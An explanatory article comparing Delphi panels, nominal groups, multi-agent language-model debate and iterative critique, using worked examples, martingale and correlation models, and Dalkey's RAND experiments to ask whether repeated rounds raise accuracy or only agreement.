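# Do repeated rounds of multi-agent critique improve accuracy or only produce agreement?

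## What are Delphi panels, nominal groups and multi-agent debate?

The Delphi method, the nominal group technique and multi-agent debate are procedures for getting a single answer from several participants. Each participant answers alone, learns something about the others' answers, and may then answer again. The Delphi method (1953) and the nominal group technique (around 1970) use panels of people. Multi-agent debate, which took its best-known form in 2023, uses large language models instead.

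*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a record of one such debate. Three copies of ChatGPT received a multiple-choice problem about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, the eight products add up to 1001, and the task is to find the sum of the face numbers. The copies first answered 18, 1001 and 31. Each then read the other two solutions, and all three answered 31. That is correct, because the sum of the corner products equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

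In another record from the same paper, two copies had to work out how many people attended a concert if a report of 48 overstated the number by 20%. One copy first answered 40, which is correct, and the other answered 38.4. After the exchange, both gave the wrong answer of 38, and each wrote that it agreed with the other.

A user who sees only the last line of these records sees unanimity both times. The exchange clearly made a difference in the cube problem, since three different answers would have left a vote with no winner. But the user cannot tell from the last line whether the copies that switched had found their mistakes or had merely adopted a neighbour's answer. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three agreeing agents may amount to three pieces of evidence or to "one decision copied through a communication network".

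### Delphi panels

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1953 as a way to use expert opinion when firm knowledge is lacking. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes three defining features and the reason for each. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals; Dalkey observed that how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback gives participants only a summary of the previous answers, which keeps out talk that serves personal or group interests rather than the problem. The statistical group response, usually a median, reduces the pressure to conform because the panel can produce an answer without its members agreeing.

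Dalkey's own experiments used the routine in its simplest form. Students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote down estimates for 20 almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. The experimenters calculated the median and quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers) for each question and gave these figures to the students without names. The students then estimated again. In one version, they made four sets of estimates. The median of the last set counted as the group's answer, even if individual answers were still far apart.

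Estimates converged from one round to the next, and more often than not the median also moved closer to the correct answer. Dalkey considered the gain in accuracy the important finding, and said that convergence would be undesirable if it moved estimates away from the correct answer.

Many later Delphi studies aim for agreement instead. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the version common in health research. Experts rate a list of statements, such as whether an indicator of good prescribing is appropriate, and add comments. In the second questionnaire, each expert sees the same statements with their own earlier rating, the panel's median and a selection of the comments. Most studies stop there, so each expert gets one chance to revise. The researchers decide in advance what will count as consensus. On one common nine-point scale,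 a statement is appropriate if its median is 7 or more, unless at least a third of the panel rates it at the opposite end. There is often no true value to compare the ratings with, so a Delphi study that reports consensus may not have tested accuracy.

### Nominal groups

The American management scholars André Delbecq, Andrew Van de Ven and David Gustafson developed the nominal group technique in the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to *Ideometrics*, a review of methods for generating and ranking ideas, they wanted a meeting that outspoken people could not take over.

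The participants in a nominal group, ideally no more than seven, sit in one room and write down ideas in silence for up to twenty minutes. The facilitator then goes round the table taking one idea from each person, recording it word for word and allowing no debate, until nobody has anything to add. The group then discusses the ideas to clarify them and merge similar ones. Finally, each participant privately picks a handful, often five, and gives five points to the most important and one to the least. The facilitator adds up the points. As McMillan and colleagues note, participants have no anonymity while they talk, but their scores are confidential, and they need not agree with every idea on the list.

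The technique also works for estimates. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a variant in which each forecaster makes a forecast alone and explains it to the group. The forecasters then assess and rank the forecasts anonymously, and the moderator combines them, commonly as a weighted average.

### Multi-agent debate

In the format of Du and colleagues, several copies of one language model first solve a problem separately. Their answers can differ because the software chooses each next word partly at random. A program then adds the other copies' complete replies to each copy's next prompt, with an instruction to update its answer using them as additional advice. All copies revise simultaneously, and the program can repeat this step any number of times. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies and two rounds to limit computation.

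Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe multi-agent debate formally in *Debate or Vote*. Each model first answers a question. In each round that follows, every model answers again, using the question and the answers it can see from the previous round. After T rounds, a voting function returns the most common answer. If T is zero, the models exchange nothing and the procedure is a majority vote, which researchers also call self-consistency when all the answers come from one model.

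A round is one cycle in which participants see feedback on earlier answers and may revise their own. The independent first answers come before this cycle, so Choi et al. and Batra et al. call them round 0, but Dalkey and Du et al. call them round 1.

### Iterative critique

In an iterative critique loop, a model writes a single draft, a critic points out its faults, the model revises it, and the cycle repeats. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pattern to Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model both writes and critiques. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic is a separately trained model that receives the question, the first draft, and all earlier critiques and revisions before each new critique.

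Critique is weakest when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. If the answer is wrong because the model lacked a fact, a second pass by the same model will not supply it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared revision with and without outside feedback. When models revised their own answers without feedback, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% over repeated attempts and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With targeted outside feedback, the stronger models of that year produced near-perfect answers within five turns.

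Debate and critique are also used in scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The hope is that a person who could not have found an answer, or the flaw in one, can still judge an argument about it. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this from debate used to generate answers, because in oversight the competing arguments go to a judge and the debaters don't need to agree.

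### The form they share

In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reduce such procedures to five steps. An agent states an opinion, receives some information, can revise the opinion, may repeat the cycle, and passes on a final opinion, which someone may combine with those of other agents. They call these procedures "multi-agent revise and resubmit systems". The agents are usually people, but the term also covers companies, chatbots, and mixtures of people and machines.

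Delphi and multi-agent debate fit this description closely, while nominal groups and critique loops fit it more loosely. Participants in a classic nominal group judge the ideas only once, in the private vote. In a critique loop, only the author revises, and there are usually no separate answers to combine.

| | Delphi panel | Nominal group | Multi-agent debate | Iterative critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
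| Who sees what | Everyone sees a summary of the panel's answers | Everyone hears every idea | Each model reads the others' full replies | The critic reads the draft, the author reads the critique |
| Are authors named? | No | Yes in discussion, no in the vote | No, but each model can tell its own reply from the rest | Only by role |
| Are reasons shared? | Sometimes, as selected comments | Yes, aloud | Yes, in full | Yes, as criticism |
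| Must participants agree? | No, though many studies set a consensus threshold | No | No, though they usually end up agreeing | No |
| How is the answer taken? | Median of the last answers | Sum of private scores | Majority vote over the last answers | The last revision |

These differences limit how far findings about one method apply to the others. Dalkey's students saw little more than three numbers per question, while a model in a debate reads every other participant's written reasons for their answer. A critique loop has no median or vote, so it doesn't average out random errors.

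The shared form does not guarantee that opinions will improve. Bolger and colleagues count among its models the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which tested whether a participant would follow a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. Everyone else in the group was working for the experimenter. As on a Delphi panel, the participant had an opinion, received information and could revise that opinion. Bolger and colleagues look for "virtuous opinion change", by which they mean change for the better.

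### Accuracy, agreement and conformity

Accuracy is how close a group's answers are to the truth, measured by the share of questions it gets right or, for numerical estimates, the distance from the true value. Agreement is how close the participants' answers are to one another. Measuring agreement doesn't require an answer key, so it is tempting to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Stated agreement is a poor measure of whether models' answers agree. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss opinion questions and varied the tone of the instructions. Models declared strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first.

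Conformity means changing an answer because others hold a different one, whether or not their reasons are good. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test, in which a model conforms if it keeps its answer when asked to reconsider alone but switches to another participant's answer after seeing only what the others chose, without their reasons. The study ran five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on exam questions they had disagreed about. Of the 3,277 answers that the copies kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29%) changed to another copy's answer after the others' choices were shown. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

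Wrong unanimity occurs when all participants give the same wrong answer. It matters because many users take a split vote as a warning. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a panel in which a single round of debate removed nearly all disagreement. By round 3, every wrong decision was unanimous, so none of them came with a split vote to warn users.

Batra and colleagues also measure the value of a group's agreement by its number of effective independent voters, which is how many fully independent voters would correct as many errors by voting as the group does. For three agents, this number is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question. Three agents count as three voters when ρ is 0, one and a half when it is 0.5, and one when it is 1, meaning they are always right or wrong together.

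### Two baselines

If a debate among three models scores higher than one model alone, the gain could come from the exchange, from having three answers instead of one, or from giving each model a second try. A fair test of the exchange has to control for the other two.

A majority vote over the first answers is a baseline that controls for the number of answers. It takes little extra work, since the debate produces those answers anyway, and it often gives the same result as the debate. Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous. In 73–83% of them, depending on the model, the final answer was the one the original majority had given. For a Delphi panel, the equivalent baseline is the median of the first estimates.

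Unreadable answers can distort this comparison. Batra and colleagues found that models gave first answers that the scoring program could not read more often than they did later ones. Counting these answers as wrong makes the vote look worse than it is and debate look better, so they compared the two only on questions where every answer was readable.

Separating the effect of debate from the effect of a second try requires a reflection control, in which the models reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. In the main experiment of Hao and colleagues, 37% of the answers on disputed questions changed under this condition. The rate varied by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same benchmark. It also varies with the wording of the prompt. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers after a neutral request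 to answer again and 17% after an explicit request to reconsider. A reflection control is therefore useful only to the extent that its model and prompt match those of the debate.

Hao and colleagues compared debate with two baselines, a vote over the models' first answers and a round of solitary reflection. On 4,900 questions, the vote over first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.35% after one round in which the models read each other's full reasoning, and to the same 77.35% after one round in which each model reflected alone. The exchange of reasoning used 57% more text than reflection. Compared with reflection, debate turned 107 wrong group answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones.

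## How can agreement rise while accuracy does not?

Participants agree more whenever they move towards one another's answers, but this makes them more accurate only if they move towards the truth more often than away from it. A small example, worked out exactly, shows how much agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy.

### Three agents and a two-option question

Suppose three agents answer a question with two options. Their first answers are independent, and each has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), exactly two 43.2%, exactly one 28.8%, and none 6.4%.

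A majority vote gives the right answer whenever at least two of the three agents have it, which is 64.8% of the time. All three agree on a wrong answer 6.4% of the time. Agreement is informative at this stage, because the agents are right 77% of the time when all three agree, while the majority is right only 60% of the time when they split two to one.

Suppose the three agents then see one another's answers and revise until they agree. If they all copy one member at random, the average agent is still right 60% of the time. The group's accuracy falls from 64.8% to 60%, because the group answer is now just one agent's answer, and all three are wrong together the other 40% of the time.

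Suppose instead that all the agents adopt the initial majority answer. The group answer cannot change, so its accuracy stays at 64.8%. But every lone agent with the right answer gives it up, so the rate of unanimous wrong answers rises from 6.4% to 35.2%. The average agent's accuracy also rises, from 60% to 64.8%. An experimenter who compared the agents before and after the round would find a real gain, but a vote over their first answers would have produced the same group answer without the round.

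### When minorities win

For a round to beat the vote, some majorities have to give way, and they need to be the wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of splits with two wrong agents in which the lone right agent wins the others over. Let *b* be the share of splits with two right agents in which the lone wrong agent does so. If the majority prevails in all other splits, the group's accuracy is

0.648 + 0.288*a* − 0.432*b*

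The round therefore helps only if *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*. Being slightly more persuasive than a lone wrong agent is not enough for a lone right one, because agents that are usually right produce more splits with a lone wrong member than with a lone right member. If lone right agents win 25% of their splits and lone wrong agents win 20% of theirs, accuracy falls to 63.4%. With 30% and 10%, it rises to 69.1%.

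| What happens after the first answers | Average agent right | Group answer right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a vote over the first answers) | 60% | 64.8% | 6.4% |
| All copy one member at random | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| All adopt the first majority's answer | 64.8% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| Lone right agents win 30% of their splits, lone wrong agents 10% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 30.9% |

If a group always ends in agreement, all its wrong answers are unanimous. Even in the last row, where the round clearly improves accuracy, groups are unanimously wrong almost five times as often as they were before the exchange.

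The threshold for improving accuracy also rises with the agents' ability. If each agent is right with probability *p*, then *a* must exceed *b* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That factor is 1.5 when *p* is 0.6, 4 when it is 0.8 and 9 when it is 0.9. Strong agents have little to gain from a round unless a right answer comes with something the others can recognise, such as a calculation they can check.

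For accuracy to rise, participants who are right must keep their answers more often than participants who are wrong. Copying a random member does not meet this condition because right and wrong majorities give way equally often (*a* and *b* are both one third). When Hao and colleagues compared debate with solitary reflection, they similarly found that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Batra and colleagues found that the first majority usually prevails, but this does not show whether the exceptions were mostly corrections or mostly new mistakes.

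Both shares could also be close to zero. In the opinion debates that Qian ran with 2026 models, members switched options in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. If *a* and *b* were both 5% in the three-agent example, a round would lower accuracy only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

### Debate as a fair game

The example takes *a* and *b* as given. Choi and colleagues derive the outcome from an update rule in which an agent treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence for that answer.

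They represent an agent's belief by a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The numbers can be pictured as counts of coloured balls in an urn. An agent with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. To answer, the agent draws one such set and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer equals its share of the balls.

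The total number of balls measures how firmly the agent holds its belief. An agent with 300 balls for the correct answer and 200 against it also answers correctly 60% of the time, but a few extra balls will hardly change that rate.

In each round, an agent adds one ball for every answer it reads, including its own. If three agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, each has eight balls after one round. If all three first answers were right, six of the eight balls are for the right answer, and each agent's belief in it rises to 75%. With two right answers it is 62.5%, with one 50% and with none 37.5%. The average of these four figures, weighted by how often each case occurs (21.6%, 43.2%, 28.8% and 6.4%), is exactly 60%, the same as the agents' starting belief.

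The general proof takes one more line. Suppose an agent has *A* balls, a share *p* of them for the right answer, and reads *n* answers. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of *p*, it can expect *np* of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then

(*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

During debate, the agents' belief in the correct answer behaves like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Some debates push belief towards the truth and others push it away, and on average the two effects cancel.

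If talking does not help on average, the group's advantage over a single agent has to come from voting. A vote amplifies a small lead because chance errors scatter while the leading answer keeps collecting support. With independent agents that are right 60% of the time, a vote of five is right 68% of the time, a vote of eleven 75%, and a vote of 101 about 98%. With more than two options, the right answer does not even need to have a probability above one half. Choi and colleagues prove that it only has to be the likeliest answer. If there are *K* options and the right one leads the runner-up by a margin Δ, then for any number of agents *N* above *K*/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

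1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²)

This bound approaches 1 as *N* grows, but it is very loose. In the 60–40 example it applies only above 50 agents, and for 101 agents it guarantees a success rate of just 16%, when the true figure is about 98%. The bound is useful because it shows that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as agents are added, provided each agent is more likely to choose the right answer than any other. If each of three agents is right only 40% of the time, their vote is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes errors more frequent.

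The theorem about debate concerns each agent's expected belief, and the vote can still change after a round. In the urn example, all three agents finish the round with the same mixture of balls, so they might all be at 75% or all be at 37.5%. If they now answer again, they are unanimous 31.4% of the time, up from 28%, and unanimously wrong 7.8% of the time, up from 6.4%. A vote over the new answers is right 64.2% of the time, down from 64.8%, although no agent has become less accurate on average. Agreement rises because the agents have read the same answers, without any pressure to conform.

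Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds, and describe it as essentially flat. In many cases it was. Copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B, for example, stayed at 80% on medical questions. But on formal logic they fell from 49% to 40%, which looks more like a drift than chance, though the test has only 126 questions. Another exception was Llama3.1-8B, whose copies gained six points in arithmetic between the first and second rounds.

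In a second, more direct check, the researchers ran the next round of a formal logic debate five times from the same state and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before. The differences ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 points. This supports the idea that a single round is a fair game, but it is weaker evidence for the ball-counting rule, because other rules, such as having each agent copy a random member, also keep average accuracy the same.

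### What if the assumptions fail?

The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true if all agents start out alike and each reads all of them. It is also true if an agent reads only its own last answer, so in this model reflecting alone, like debate, neither helps nor hurts on average.

Suppose two agents differ in accuracy. One has four balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so it is right 80% of the time. The other has two for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so it is right 40% of the time. After they read each other's answers, the stronger agent falls to about 74% on average and the weaker one rises to about 46%, so their average accuracy is still 60%. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that the expected average stays the same when unlike agents all read one another and hold their beliefs equally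 firmly.

The pair's expected average accuracy changes if the agents also differ in firmness. If the stronger agent has 16 balls for the right answer and four against it, its accuracy is still 80% but it is harder to move, and the pair's expected average after one round is about 62%. If the weaker agent is the firmer one instead, with eight balls for the right answer and 12 against it, the average falls to about 58%. Rounds therefore help when the more accurate agent is also the firmer one, which is another form of the earlier condition about holding one's ground.

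Who reads whom also affects how beliefs change. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line, where the middle one reads both neighbours and the agents at the ends read only the middle one. Each starts with a 50% belief in the correct answer, but only the first agent answers correctly. Their beliefs then become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent's belief is now above the average of the three (about 38%), so its expected belief drifts slightly downwards in the next round. Choi and colleagues expect this kind of drift to be small in short debates.

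Another assumption is that every answer carries equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence goes with correctness. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the extra weight has no such effect. In the same paper, more varied first answers can improve the group's starting point, but they don't make the debate itself raise expected belief in the right answer.

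Agents may also judge what they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add what they call a private critique to the urn, meaning extra balls that an agent allots after examining the other replies. The expected belief then rises by

δ / (*A* + *C*)

where *C* is the number of balls the agent adds in the round, *A* is the number it already had, and δ measures how much more of the critique goes to the right answer than the agent's existing belief would have given it. In the three-agent example, suppose each agent adds one critique ball and places it on the right answer 80% of the time. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises from 60% to 62.2%. The next round adds only 1.4 points, partly because the urn is fuller and new balls count for less. If δ is negative, the critique does harm.

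From this, Liu and colleagues predict that accuracy improves in the early rounds, peaks soon and may then fall. The gains from critique shrink with each round while the agents' answers grow more alike, so voting helps less. The formula cannot be used to determine whether a particular model's critiques are any good, because δ has to be measured.

The original update rule leaves out the content of the replies. In the cube problem, the three copies of ChatGPT first gave three different answers, so each answer would have received one ball. The ball counts therefore don't explain why all three settled on 31. More likely, one reply contained a solution the others could follow.

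Hu and colleagues (2025) model debate as inference about hidden concepts and prove that it can outperform a majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this result alongside the martingale theorem. The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions about what an agent learns from a reply. Which one applies to a given system is an empirical question.

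A similar dispute concerns open-ended tasks. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem does not apply to creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and a judge scores quality on a continuous scale. Choi and colleagues suggest counting clusters of similar responses instead. The 2026 paper's objection is sound as far as the proof goes, but it only removes a reason to expect no improvement, without giving a reason to expect any.

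### How many independent voters are left?

The benefit of voting depends on agents making different mistakes. The three-agent formula for effective independent voters extends to *N* agents as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between any two agents' correctness (ρ in the three-agent version).

The formula comes from comparing the variance of votes by independent and correlated agents. If each agent is right with probability *p*, the share of right votes among *n* independent agents has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proves that correlation multiplies the variance of a vote total by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, because agents that err together do not cancel one another's errors. The effective number is the *n* at which an independent group's share of right votes would have the same variance as the real group's.

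| Agents | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1 |

Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore limits any group to the equivalent of two independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that this limit can apply even when agents don't communicate. Nine language models from seven model families judged separately whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones and limits any number of similar judges to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of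 the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The formula assumes that all pairs of agents are equally correlated, but Kohli got nearly the same number with a second method that does not need this assumption. Interpreting *r* is harder, because it does not show why agents succeed and fail together. They may have copied one another, learned the same misconception in training, or found the same questions difficult. Isolating the effect of an exchange requires comparing debate with a reflection control, as Batra and colleagues did when they found that three debating agents were worth little more than one voter.

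A low effective number also does not mean that the group's answer has become worse. Three agents count as one voter whether they all copy a random member or all adopt the first majority's answer, but the group is right 60% of the time in the first case and 64.8% in the second. In the second case, each agent's answer already reflects all three first answers, so another vote adds nothing. In both cases, the three final answers cannot be treated as three separate confirmations.

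### Averaging numerical estimates

Delphi panels often estimate quantities, where an answer can be wrong by a little or a lot. The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard simple model for this case in 1974. In each round, every participant replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they can see, including their own. The weights express trust and add up to one.

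Suppose three forecasters estimate 80, 100 and 150, and the true value is 120. The mean is 110. If each forecaster moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 95, 105 and 130. The gap between the highest and lowest falls from 70 to 35, but the mean is still 110. Further rounds bring the forecasters closer to 110 and leave the mean 10 short of the truth. The average forecaster's error shrinks from 30 to 16.7 after one round, and towards 10 in the long run. Like agents that adopt the majority's answer, the forecasters improve by moving towards a group answer that was available from the start.

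The mean stays the same only if each forecaster receives as much total weight as they give. If everyone gives half their weight to the forecaster who estimated 80 and a quarter to each of the others, the group agrees on 102.5. If they instead favour the forecaster who estimated 150, the group agrees on 120, which is exactly right. Both groups reach full agreement in one round, so the speed of agreement doesn't indicate which group to trust. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Jackson and Golub, 2010) makes the general point that a group can combine any speed of learning with any degree of accuracy.

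Jackson and Golub show that if first estimates are independent and correct on average, a group converges on the truth as it grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero. Otherwise, that member's error still affects the group's estimate, however large the group becomes. This is consistent with a University of Pennsylvania experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates became less accurate in networks where communication ran through a central member.

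The condition that first estimates are correct on average often fails on tasks that require memory or mental calculation, because whole groups err in the same direction. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that communication then pulls individuals closer to a biased collective estimate. They also found that people combine estimates by a weighted geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high numbers than ordinary averaging does. With equal weights, a geometric mean would bring the three forecasters to agree on about 106 instead of 110, which is further from the truth in this case.

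Delphi panels usually report a median, which can move even when the mean does not. The forecasters' median starts at 100, rises to 105 after one round of halfway moves and approaches 110. This reduces the error if the true value is 120 but increases it if the true value is 90. The median rises because one forecaster started far above the other two, even though no one has learned anything new about the true value. Experiments on people have also had mixed results. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* lists studies in which seeing others' estimates helped groups and studies in which it led to bias and herding.

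In the Pennsylvania experiment, group estimates improved in networks without a central member. Equal averaging cannot explain an improvement in the mean, because it leaves the mean unchanged. One possible explanation is that the people nearest the truth moved least, which is also what helped the urn agents. Dalkey reported that students who kept their answers had started closer to the truth than those who changed them.

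## Do Delphi rounds make human panels more accurate?

On factual questions with known answers, one round of Delphi feedback usually moves a panel's median somewhat closer to the truth. The members' estimates converge much more than the median improves. Dalkey found both effects in panels of students at RAND in 1968. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the gain comes from the feedback and whether expert panels would show the same gain.

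### The RAND experiments

Dalkey's students did not know the answers to the almanac questions, but they could usually work out an estimate. To guess John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential vote in Texas, for example, a student could start from the state's population and its political leanings. Two answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured errors as ratios, counting half the true value as an error of the same size as double the true value.

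The main result combines eleven panels that each answered 20 questions. Between the first and second rounds, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. No panel had more losses than gains.

These counts do not measure how far the medians moved, and Dalkey described the improvement as less dramatic than the convergence. One reason is that many first medians were already close to the truth and had little room to improve. When the first median was very accurate, the second was worse on average.

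Dalkey suggested that skipping the second round might be better on such questions, if the organisers could identify them. The spread of the first-round estimates and the students' average rating of their own confidence or competence in that round help to do this. On questions with an average rating of at least 3 out of 5, the median was off by an average factor of 1.15 when the estimates were close together and 4.8 when they were furthest apart. The ratings did not help identify the most accurate students, because those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate as a group than the whole panel.

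### Feedback or a second try?

The students might have improved because they thought again. Dalkey tested this in two experiments with a reflection control, in which students gave new estimates without feedback. After a day's wait, the median improved on 9 questions and worsened on 9. After half an hour, it improved on 4 and worsened on 7. A comparison panel that saw the medians and quartiles improved on 8 and worsened on 5.

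The two panels that had reconsidered alone then received feedback before a third round. The half-hour panel improved on 9 questions and worsened on 5, while the one-day panel improved on 6 and worsened on 6. Dalkey wrote that both panels showed definite improvement, but only the half-hour panel did.

Across all three panels, the first feedback led to 23 gains and 16 losses, compared with 13 gains and 16 losses for reconsidering alone. The difference favours feedback, but chance could easily produce it with so few questions. Dalkey's evidence that medians improve in the second round is therefore much stronger than the evidence that feedback causes the improvement.

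### The pull of the median

Moving everyone's estimate towards the median does not by itself make the median more accurate. Suppose five students estimate 20, 40, 50, 90 and 200, with a median of 50. If each moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 35, 45, 50, 70 and 125, and the median is still 50. The median changes only if someone's estimate crosses it or the middle student changes their estimate. For example, if the student at 40 moves to 60 instead of 45, the median becomes 60.

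To explain the improvement, Dalkey divided the students into "holdouts", who kept their first estimate, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first estimates were more accurate than the swingers' and tended to be closer to the median.

Suppose a panel has equal numbers of holdouts, whose estimates average 100, and swingers, whose estimates average 40, so the panel's mean is 70. If the holdouts' mean is more accurate than the panel's, the truth must be above 85, the midpoint between the two. When the swingers see the feedback and their average moves from 40 to 60, the panel's mean rises to 80, which is closer than 70 to any value above 85. The panel becomes more accurate even if nobody has learned anything about the question, because the round in effect gives more weight to the holdouts.

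After feedback, the number of questions on which the whole panel was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. Convergence alone can explain this increase if the truth lies between the two means, although Dalkey argued that it could not. If the truth is 86 in the example, the holdouts start with an error of 14 and the panel with an error of 16. After the swingers move, the panel's error falls to 6.

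How far individual students moved is better evidence. Among students who were equally far from the median, those who were farther from the truth changed their estimates more. Dalkey inferred that the students had some relevant knowledge they had not used the first time, and that feedback somehow led them to use it. Even so, the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

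This imbalance makes agreement harder to interpret. In the first round, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the estimates, so a wide spread was a useful warning of error. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the estimates had converged too much for the accuracy gained. Anyone who trusted a narrow spread equally in both rounds would be overconfident in the second.

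Dalkey hoped to weaken the pull toward the median by telling students only where they ranked in the panel, for example that their estimate was higher than 80% of the others. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested this in *The Delphi Method, IV* and found that it worked no better than the usual feedback. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, however, led to more changed answers and a statistically significant gain in accuracy. But that fact came from outside the panel, and the organisers could have supplied it before the first estimates.

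Asking for a range also looked promising. In two of the 1968 experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. One of these panels improved on 14 questions and worsened on 5, and the other improved on 10 and worsened on 1. A panel that gave single numbers improved on 7 and worsened on 1. The first range panel's result is hard to interpret because that panel received means instead of medians, and the means happened to be closer to the truth.

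### Later rounds, reasons and discussion

In one of the RAND experiments, small panels made four rounds of estimates and gave reasons in some of them. Their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. The experiment had no comparison panel, so Dalkey could not tell whether the reasons caused the decline.

In a controlled test that followed, two panels answered 20 questions over three rounds. In one panel, students wrote down their reasons if their second estimate lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers. Everyone in that panel read a summary of these reasons before the third round. The other panel saw only numbers.

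| Change in the median | Feedback before round 3 | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 to round 2 | Numbers only | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| | Numbers and reasons | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Round 2 to round 3 | Numbers only | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| | Numbers and reasons | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Round 1 to round 3 | Numbers only | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| | Numbers and reasons | 8 | 1 | 11 |

After the students read the reasons, the median changed on 12 questions, compared with 5 in the panel that saw only numbers. Most of the extra changes made the median less accurate. None of the differences was statistically significant, and each condition had only one panel, so the test does not show that reasons do harm. Dalkey concluded that the reasons had not made the panel more accurate. They came from students who were guessing, so experts' reasons might have been more useful.

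With only numerical feedback, a third round had little effect. The median stayed the same on 15 of 20 questions in this test and on 11 of 20 in the comparison panel from the one-day reflection experiment.

Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five, and each group answered half of the 20 questions by questionnaire and half by discussion. In the discussions, a randomly chosen leader followed a set procedure, having the group list what it knew, work out the answer in several ways and, if possible, agree on one. The Delphi median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

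In another experiment, 23 people completed one Delphi round, which improved the median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. They then discussed the questions, almost all in groups of three, and gave new estimates, which improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8. Over both steps, the median improved on 11 questions and worsened on 9, so the discussion did not add to the gain from the Delphi round and may have undone part of it.

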